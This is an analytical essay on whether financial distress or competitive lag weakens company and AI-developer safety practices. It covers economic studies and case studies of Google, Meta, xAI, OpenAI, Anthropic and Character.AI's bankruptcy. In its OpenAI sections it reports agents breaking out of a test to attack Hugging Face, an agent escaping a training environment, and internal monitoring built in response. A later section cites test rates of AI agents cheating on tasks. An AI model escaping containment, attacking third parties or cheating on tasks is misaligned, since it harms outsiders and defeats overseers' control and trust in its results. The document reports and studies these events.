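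Under Superfund, the American law on toxic waste sites, the government can make polluters pay for cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million a site. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may pursue its parent company. Federal appeals courts in some regions used to hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while courts elsewhere protected parents much more. The Supreme Court then ruled that a parent in any region is liable only if it directly ran the polluting site or had abused the corporate form.

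Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where parent companies gained liability protection with plants in regions where little changed. After accounting for each plant's parent company and the chemicals the plant used, they found that plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic pollution of the ground by 5 to 9% relative to the others.

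The details fit a liability explanation. In a 2020 version of the paper, Akey and Appel reported that production and employment at the affected plants did not change, but the plants made fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes. Plants without a parent company, which had no reason to respond to the ruling, polluted no more than before. Share prices of the parents with the most affected plants rose by about 1% relative to others in the days around the court hearing, though they did not move when the court ruled.

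The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. Among publicly traded companies, it was about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress. Shavell's model of judgment-proof injurers would predict this, since protection from liability is worth most to a company that might really fail to pay. Akey and Appel advise caution here because the affected and unaffected plants within these groups also differed in other ways.

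The main result has weaknesses too. The plants fell under only 11 regional courts, so some other change in the affected regions could have contributed, although the result held when Akey and Appel removed each region in turn. Companies report the pollution figures themselves. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, which makes the average hard to interpret. Among plants that already polluted the ground, the increase was 7.5 to 9.6%.

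Many of the parent companies were financially healthy and needed only a subsidiary that could go bankrupt without them. Texas tried to close this gap for oil wells by requiring operators to post bonds. Limited liability can therefore weaken safety even at rich companies, though the effect seems strongest at poor ones. Research on airlines by Dionne and colleagues, which Cohn and Wardlaw cite, gives some support for this difference. It found that debt affected the likelihood of accidents only at airlines that owed more than they owned.

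### The missing gamblers

None of this shows companies betting their survival on a long shot, but economists have looked for such bets in oil drilling. In the years Gilje (2016) studied in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, 4.3% of development wells failed, compared with 26.4% of exploratory wells. Companies drill development wells where they already know there is oil or gas, and exploratory wells in the hope of finding a new field or reservoir. But in 13% of the years for which a company reported results, it found reserves worth at least ten times what it had spent exploring. A well takes from a month to a few months to drill, so a large discovery could rescue a company before its debts fell due.

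US oil and gas companies put a smaller share of their investment into exploration when they were close to failure, according to a 2015 draft by Gilje covering 184 companies from 1997 to 2010. Exploration averaged 32% of a company's investment. The share was lower by about a fifth of that average when a company was among the most indebted 25%, and by about a quarter of it in the year before a bankruptcy.

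A company might borrow more because it plans to drill safer wells, so Gilje also used the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. He matched companies with similar debts but different mixes of oil and gas, so the collapses hurt some much more than others. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% for the companies hit hardest, and from 4% to 18% for the rest. Afterwards, the hardest-hit companies cut the exploratory share of their investment, relative to the others, by three quarters of the average share. Both groups invested similar amounts in total, so the hardest-hit companies had moved money into safer wells.

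Only 16 companies in the data went bankrupt, so the figure for the final year is uncertain. Gilje also left out the year of each price collapse and compared the year before with the year after, so a well drilled in desperation in mid-2008 would not be counted. "Risk" here means the chance of finding nothing, and Gilje did not measure whether the companies drilled carelessly.

*Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (Rauh, 2009) found that financially weak companies mostly avoided gambling with their pension funds, even though they had a reason to gamble. A company that promises its staff fixed pensions must make up any shortfall in the fund, but if it goes bankrupt, a government insurer covers much of the shortfall. This gives a weak company an incentive to put the fund into shares. Yet companies with poor credit ratings and underfunded pensions held more government debt and cash, while strong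 companies with well-funded pensions held more shares. The pattern also appeared within individual companies as their finances changed, which makes it less likely that cautious companies just happened to be weak ones.

*Risk shifting in pension investment* disputes this, arguing that gambling makes sense only if a company is in distress and its pension fund is also severely short of money, so an average over all weak companies can fail to show it. The evidence on investments and on plans that the insurer took over is consistent with gambling in those cases. There was less gambling in Britain, where the pension insurer charges riskier plans more.

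Other results are mixed. Gilje cites two studies of companies in distress. Andrade and Kaplan looked at 31 such companies and found no unusually risky investments, while Eisdorfer found signs of gambling, in that distressed companies invested more when markets were volatile. Reviewing the research in 2018, Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa wrote in *In the Path of the Storm* that evidence of industrial managers gambling in this way had "remained elusive". Banks may be an exception. Economists have studied such gambles in the savings and loan crisis and in the 2008 crisis, but Gilje doubts that the findings apply to industrial companies, because governments backed the banks' debts.

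### Why neglect is more common than bold bets

Oil and gas companies in financial distress seem to neglect safety even though they avoid risky bets. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, a preliminary paper by Bellon and Boualam (2024), found that these companies pollute more intensively as they become more distressed. Polluting saves money now at the risk of a large bill later. Lenders may be part of the reason these companies are cautious about bets but careless about pollution.

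Gilje found that the companies that cut back on exploration were mostly those with more bank debt, debts due soon, or strict loan covenants. A company that lost its money on dry wells would soon breach the financial limits in its loan contract, and the bank could then step in, even though it had not forbidden exploration.

Lenders have much less reason to object to a skipped repair than to a gamble with their money, because skipping the repair leaves more cash for repayments. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased after companies broke a loan covenant and their lenders intervened. It attributes the increase to pressure from lenders to cut costs. Intervention that stops a company from gambling with its lenders' money may therefore make the company more dangerous to everyone else.

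Neglecting maintenance is also easier than drilling exploratory wells. A manager can postpone maintenance without asking anyone, and often nothing goes wrong for years, whereas exploratory drilling requires new money and shows up in the accounts.

Rushing a project to help secure funding falls between neglect and a bet. In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020) followed individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies. Heavily indebted companies finished projects early, even though this reduced what the projects would eventually earn. They hurried most just before renegotiating their loans, apparently because completed wells made better collateral. An AI developer about to seek new funding has a similar reason to release a model early, since a product with customers is easier to show investors than one still in testing.

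### How far the evidence carries to AI

The measured effects are modest. If financial trouble raised an AI developer's chance of causing a disaster by about a tenth, as it did for injuries, a 5% chance would become about 5.5%. That increase would matter if the disaster were large enough, but it wouldn't make failing companies the main source of danger, because a careless leading company with a better model could easily add more risk.

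The effect may be larger in AI. Most of these studies compare ordinary good and bad years, and few of the companies were about to close. Airlines and factories must also meet detailed safety rules whatever their finances, which limits how much they can cut, while AI developers choose more of their own safeguards. If Rose was right that small airlines reacted more strongly because they had more freedom, AI developers may react even more strongly.

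A large company can pay for almost any single workplace injury, so the injury studies mostly show the effect of a shortage of cash. They show little about how a company behaves when it faces damages many times its value. Akey and Appel's study is closer to that situation, because cleanup claims can exceed everything a subsidiary owns. Three of the largest claims, for between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion, were against companies that went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of each. But none of the studies covers a rare catastrophe. Even the pollution behind the cleanup claims built up gradually, and regulators could measure it.

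Researchers also could not repeat these studies with AI disasters, because Rose needed three decades of accidents to detect a link and there are only a handful of frontier developers. They would have to count lesser events, such as misuse that got past a filter or tests that a company skipped before a release. They would then face a worse version of the problem Rose had with incidents, because a developer that has dismissed its testers will find fewer faults in its models and may look safer as a result.

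The evidence that distressed companies avoid bold bets is least reassuring for a developer with a finished model that it hasn't fully tested. The companies Gilje studied had to spend money to explore, and their banks could see them doing it. Distress pushed them toward saving cash and away from long shots. This developer can save cash and take a long shot at the same time by releasing the model early, and its lenders would probably welcome the revenue.

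Training a new frontier model in the hope of a breakthrough is much more like exploratory drilling, and the oil evidence suggests that a company close to failure would usually avoid it. But in Gilje's data, the caution appeared mainly among companies with bank loans that carried strict covenants. A developer financed by shareholders and long computing contracts may have no lender able to notice that it has started to gamble.

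## What AI companies short of money or behind their rivals have done

No frontier developer has gone bankrupt, so the evidence from the AI industry comes from companies under milder pressure. The table sorts the main cases by whether the company was short of money and whether it was behind its rivals.

| Company and period | Short of money? | Behind? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | No | Yes, in chatbots |
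| Meta, since April 2025 | No | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 | Losing heavily, but investors kept paying | Yes |
| xAI, since February 2026 | No, SpaceX owns it | Yes, but by less |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Yes, compared with its plans | In revenue, but hardly in models |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | No | No |

No frontier developer in the table was both nearly out of money and far behind its rivals. Character.AI comes closer, but it wasn't competing at the frontier.

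### Google after ChatGPT

Google had built a conversational model called LaMDA well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had let few outsiders use it. At a staff meeting that December, executives said Google had to be more careful than a startup because people trusted its answers, according to Elias (2022) in CNBC's *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology*.

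Within weeks, Google was planning to move faster. Grant (2023) described a company presentation in the New York Times article *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight*. The presentation proposed to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for quicker ethics reviews. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March.

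Some Google employees thought Bard wasn't ready. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that one had called it "worse than useless" in an internal message, and that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team. Gennai said the decision to release was not hers alone, and Google presented Bard as an experiment. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received a privacy assessment.

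Google changed how it released AI once ChatGPT had put a rival ahead. A shortage of money can't explain the change, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022. The case is useful because Google had the same owners, chief executive and reviewers before and after ChatGPT.

But ChatGPT also showed Google that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which made releasing one less risky. Google might have relaxed its rules for that reason even if it had not felt threatened. Companies that are ahead can also release a model before its safety report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then at the top of a leading public ranking, and published its model card, a short document on testing and limitations, about three weeks later.

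### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta had entered a special version, tuned to please human judges, in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes. LMArena's operators said Meta had misread what they expected from model developers. Entering the tuned version was a way to make a weak model look stronger, but it is little evidence of how Meta treated safeguards.

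Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, and it spent heavily to catch up with its rivals, including on its stake in Scale AI. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, 2025) reported that the company also planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for changes to its products. Meta said people would still review new and complicated issues.

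In August 2025, Horwitz reported in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the chatbots' looser limits to Llama 4's disappointing results. In April 2025 Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen those limits because he felt he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta disputed that he had resisted safeguards. If the account is right, fear of missing a market did matter, but Zuckerberg acted on it before the models disappointed.

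Meta had published the weights of its main models, but it became more cautious about doing so. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released this way. A year later he was arguing that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted that argument with OpenAI's decision to slow its model development. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to make Zuckerberg's argument, though many people with no stake in Meta make it too.

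### xAI

xAI's finances changed more than those of any other company in the table. In mid-2025 it was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Burning Through $1 Billion a Month as Costs Pile Up* (2025). Investors and lenders supplied $10 billion that summer and investors another $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, bought the company in February 2026 in exchange for shares. So xAI lost a lot of money but could always get more.

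xAI missed its own deadlines for publishing safety documents. In February 2025 it issued a draft of its safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but published it only in August. It released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, then published a model card about six weeks later. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*, Zeff (2025) collected criticism from researchers at two of its rivals. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, it had done at least some of the work and failed to publish it on time.

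The next failure harmed people directly. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and of children, which other users could see on X, Musk's social network. Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

In February 2026, a former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Another said that its owner, Elon Musk, was trying to make the model less restrained because he equated safety with censorship. Former employees also complained that xAI was stuck catching up with its rivals. Musk's opinions, which he could hold at any company, are one explanation for how xAI treated safety, and the race with rivals is another.

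SpaceX's money did not clearly improve safety at xAI. Grok 4.7, developed under SpaceX's ownership, was one of the worst performers in the cheating tests described below. A company that had cut safeguards only because it lacked cash should have restored them once it had some.

### How short of money OpenAI is

Unlike Meta and xAI, OpenAI has models near the frontier but worsening finances. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even if its revenue triples to about $105 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

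Reports put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The difference is $2.6 billion in share-based pay, which the smaller figure leaves out, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Share-based pay uses no cash, so the smaller figure is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills. The larger figure better reflects what its owners are giving up. Cash burn differs from both because it also depends on investment and on when bills fall due.

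OpenAI's adjusted loss grew more slowly than its revenue. Revenue rose almost 50% in the quarter to $10 billion, and the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, according to figures in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million. The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

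At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The article attributes this partly to a cool reception for GPT-6.2, released on November 17. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the stalled growth to the model's reception.

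OpenAI found it harder to raise money from investors. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, 2026). Investors complained about how fast it was spending and how little it disclosed. In October it reported annualized revenue $20 billion lower than the figure it had given them a month before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI received about $11 billion on November 6, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but was still looking for the rest in December. Its planned stock market listing has slipped to the first half of 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a lower valuation.

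OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. In July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is about 17 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, compared with about 13 years for Anthropic.

These pressures don't yet amount to financial distress. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and $11 billion in November, a total of $133 billion, against an expected cash burn of $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 together. Investors often pay for large funding rounds in installments, so OpenAI may not have all of that money yet. Still, shareholders who value the company at more than $1 trillion have a great deal to lose, so the argument about worthless shares doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's case can show whether a tightening budget weakens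 safeguards, but not what a developer would do in its last months.

### What OpenAI did about safety

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. In July, its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level defined as critical in its safety framework.

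OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while looking for evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. It also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet.

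The new monitoring system continuously checks the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system needs about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

These are real costs for a company short of cash, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays". Outsiders can check only part of that claim. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most 0.15% of its quarterly revenue of $10 billion. If the pause had delayed all of the company's growth by two weeks, it would have cost about 6% of a quarter's revenue, or $0.6 billion.

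The loss was probably smaller, at least at first. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and sold well. OpenAI therefore protected the product it was about to sell and delayed research instead, as one would expect of a company that wanted to be careful but needed the revenue.

It was still an unusual step. *OpenAI paces the frontier* notes that OpenAI had held back models from the public before, including the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, but had never announced limits on further training or on its own internal use. OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it announced these limits. 刘 (2026) pointed out in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that, at almost the same time, news came out that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter growth of 18%, which was much slower than Anthropic's.

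The weaknesses OpenAI was repairing also seem to predate its money troubles. It acknowledged that before the attack it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. That gap existed within a few months of the $122 billion funding round, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain it. A race with rivals or a failure to foresee what the models could do could explain it better.

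OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all the leading developers agree on limits, and the company gave the pause as an example of the "real competitive cost" of caution. The limits would cap how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

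OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

OpenAI has also shown that it will drop a position when it needs revenue. It put advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort, and withdrew a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor. Its need for money also led it to cut prices. The visible examples so far are commercial, but outsiders would be less likely to notice if the company skipped a safety test.

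### Caution or self-interest

Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that "safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. GPT-6's success is evidence against the second idea for the models that OpenAI was about to release, but not for the larger run that stayed on hold. An outsider could not easily tell whether a delay was due to caution or technical problems.

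Others think OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings are aimed at investors. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported this criticism in June, when both companies were preparing to go public. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) observed that within two weeks both had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs.

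A third suspicion is regulatory capture, meaning that large companies support rules because the rules would keep out smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) attributed this criticism to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others who objected to OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for closer scrutiny of open-weight models.

That explanation fits a rule against open-weight models better than it fits the November proposal. A cap on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a six-month cap could erase much of the leaders' advantage. The requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate could still favor large companies, since it would cost a small one proportionately more.

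OpenAI has a more specific interest in an agreement. If every developer had to slow down, each could spend less on its next model, which would most help OpenAI because it is burning $45 billion a year and struggling to raise $20 billion. Altman and Brockman published their proposal two weeks after a disappointing release, when OpenAI would have had reason to want a slowdown even if it also believed its own arguments.

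In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that commercial explanations for AI companies' warnings about AI risk are false. He points out that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

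This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere executive can still serve the company's interests by preferring the version of a rule that burdens rivals most. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Binding limits need someone to check compliance, and OpenAI's November proposal didn't name anyone to do this.

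The pauses are better evidence of caution than the proposal, because OpenAI gave something up by pausing while its rivals kept training, but would give up little under the proposal unless its rivals gave up something too. The pauses are still only moderately strong evidence, since both followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or regulation if the company had carried on as before.

### Anthropic's delay

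Anthropic announced a delay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, but it had far more money. Landymore says its November listing raised $81 billion. The final total of about $93.5 billion probably includes the extra shares, usually about 15%, that banks may buy in a listing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

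If Anthropic's whole growth path were set back six weeks, it would lose about 16% of a quarter's revenue, or $2.8 billion, by the same rough method as for OpenAI. That is around 3% of what it had just raised. OpenAI's loss of $0.6 billion would be about 5% of the $11 billion it managed to raise in November. Both losses are upper estimates.

The comparison gives some support to the idea that money makes caution easier. Anthropic, the rich company, slowed down without an incident forcing it to, while the company short of money slowed down after its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic also waited until after its listing, when a delay could no longer lower the price of the shares it was selling. However, Amodei had published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* by mid-October, before the listing, so his view can't have come from the money.

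The delay may also have little effect on the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Some of Anthropic's staff doubt that its wealth has made it careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best.

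### Cheating in tests

The behavior of companies' models is useful evidence alongside their statements and pauses. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Short of money, near the front |
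| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Rich, at the front |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Rich, slightly behind |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Rich owner, behind |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Rich, slightly behind |

OpenAI's model did best, though one would expect it to do badly if a shortage of money made developers careless. The three worst results came from companies that were somewhat behind. It may be too hasty to conclude from this that being behind matters and money doesn't.

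The figures can't support that. Google's two models are almost 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI and xAI. Something other than the company's finances or its overall place in the race must explain the difference.

Model size is one possible explanation. Google makes its Flash models to be fast and cheap, and a smaller model may cheat more because it can't finish the task honestly. A developer may also give its cheaper models less safety training. A fair comparison would use models of similar size and ability from each company, and these five are not matched that way.

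The timing also doesn't fit, because OpenAI must have made most of the decisions that shaped GPT-6.2 before revenue stalled in the fourth quarter. If the shortage of money affects how carefully OpenAI trains its models, the effect should appear in the ones it releases in 2027.

Cheating is also a frequent fault, and Trout argued that competition rewards developers for fixing frequent faults. A business that asks an agent to fix its software soon finds out if the agent has only hidden the errors. Low cheating rates are welcome, but they are weak evidence about a company's security, its filters, or whether it would delay a release it needed.

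### Control by one owner

Meta and xAI are both behind their rivals, but each is also controlled by one person. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX and, through it, xAI. Their companies may have weaker safeguards because one person can decide to weaken them, whether or not the company is behind.

A board or a group of founders tends to average out its members' views. A single owner can act on an extreme view in either direction, so control by one person should make companies vary more in how much risk they take, rather than make them all more reckless. An owner who became frightened of AI could stop a training run even if every other shareholder objected. But if one reckless company can do more harm than one cautious company can prevent, this variation still makes the world more dangerous. People who build a company and keep control of it may also be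 more willing to take risks than most.

The former xAI employees' remarks about censorship fit this explanation, and so does the report that Zuckerberg wanted looser chatbots before Llama 4. It would also explain why xAI did not obviously improve after SpaceX's money arrived, since the owner stayed the same.

Google fits less neatly, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and already did during the years when Google kept LaMDA from the public. Google's competitive position changed in the winter of 2022, and its willingness to take risks changed with it. xAI doesn't allow a similar comparison, because Musk founded it when OpenAI was already well ahead, and he never controlled it while it was in the lead.

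## What happens to an AI company that fails

The people running an AI company have less reason to take dangerous risks to save it if they will do well even when it fails. A founder with a job offer from Google, for example, may be less willing to gamble than one facing ruin. The prospect of a rescue can have the opposite effect, because a company that expects someone else to cover its losses may take risks it would otherwise refuse.

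### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large technology companies often hire a startup's staff and license its technology instead of buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of Inflection AI, along with most of its staff. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier to build a chatbot called Pi, but had little revenue. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for a license to Inflection's models. Part of the money went to Inflection's investors, and the remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

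A deal like this is quicker than a purchase and may attract less attention from competition regulators, although Britain's regulator reviewed this one and cleared it. It also leaves the startup's debts and lawsuits with the startup.

The license fee belongs to the startup, so in principle its creditors are paid from it before its shareholders. But the buyer pays the people it hires directly, so the startup's creditors, investors and injured users have no claim on that money. Ordinary staff can miss out too. When Google hired the chief executive and some researchers of the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion, most of the staff stayed behind. Many expected to get nothing until another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

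### How Character.AI weakened

Character.AI let users create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities. Investors put in $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about a fifth of its staff. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, much of it to buy out investors.

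The people who knew the system best had left, but the company still had millions of users, many of them teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families then sued too. Futurism reported that the company also gave up its original aim of building AGI and concentrated on entertainment.

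Character.AI tightened its safeguards as it weakened. In October 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025)). In 2026 it outlined plans to monitor conversations more closely and offer more help to users who mentioned suicide, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Outsiders can't easily tell how well a struggling company carries out such plans, but the age limit did restrict its product.

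Shavell's theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts that a company will take less care if it could not pay a large verdict. But Character.AI needed a buyer, and regulators could still have restricted its business. It also had no frontier model to bet on. It is therefore a reasonable example of a failing company that was too weak and too closely watched to gamble on safety, but it provides little evidence about how a developer with a powerful, half-tested system would act.

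Garcia's son died in February 2024, less than a year after the company's $1 billion valuation. His death, which is at the center of the best-known lawsuit, therefore happened while the company was growing and had money. This fits the view that financially healthy companies are dangerous too.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler reported that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems, and that cutting the product's running costs had not saved it.

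Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had already found another job. Disney announced on September 18 that he would become its chief technology officer on October 2 (Manfredi (2026), *Disney Taps AI Vet Karandeep Anand as Chief Technology Officer*). Disney and Character.AI also signed a services agreement dated September 18 (Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). The shared date doesn't show that either the hire or the agreement depended on the other. But an executive with a good job waiting has little reason to risk the company on a plan that will probably fail, and may also have less reason to hold out for the best price.

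### What the buyers took

Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. According to *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), a summary of a Wired report, Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could get the technology without the legal claims. Disney reportedly wanted the tools for detecting and blocking harmful content in particular, which would make these safeguards among the few things the company had left to sell.

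The rest of the business included the app, the AI models and the users' conversations. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office found that the chatbot had told users their conversations would stay private unless they gave permission, but the written policy was ambiguous (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. The standard sale contract that Character.AI filed on November 5 included none of them (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On November 16 the company signed a $10 million contract with a bidder called Smirks and Pangs. Character.AI's promises in that contract about users' consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without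 further consent*). The buyer made no promises about privacy or safety after that date. It also wanted the court to rule that it was not liable for earlier conversations.

Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale. They said it covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)). The court appointed an ombudsman to review the privacy effects of any sale.

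Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a new company owned by a venture fund. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adults' chats would move with the platform but that minors' accounts and data would not. It also said the buyer was committed to high standards of safety and privacy. The final contract and the court's order determine whether that commitment binds the buyer. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

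The two sales would raise a little over $52 million, about 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024. The founders and early investors got their money before the company failed, so the low sale price mostly hurts people who came later, including creditors and families with unpaid claims. The founders may still face claims over their own conduct. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued over the acts of Shazeer and De Freitas as well as the company's.

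### Model weights in a bankruptcy court

A US bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of a model's weights much like the sale of a machine. Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, the buyer can usually take an asset free of the seller's debts and many legal claims. But after General Motors sold its main business this way in 2009, an appeals court ruled that the new company could still face claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old one had not warned the affected drivers before the sale.

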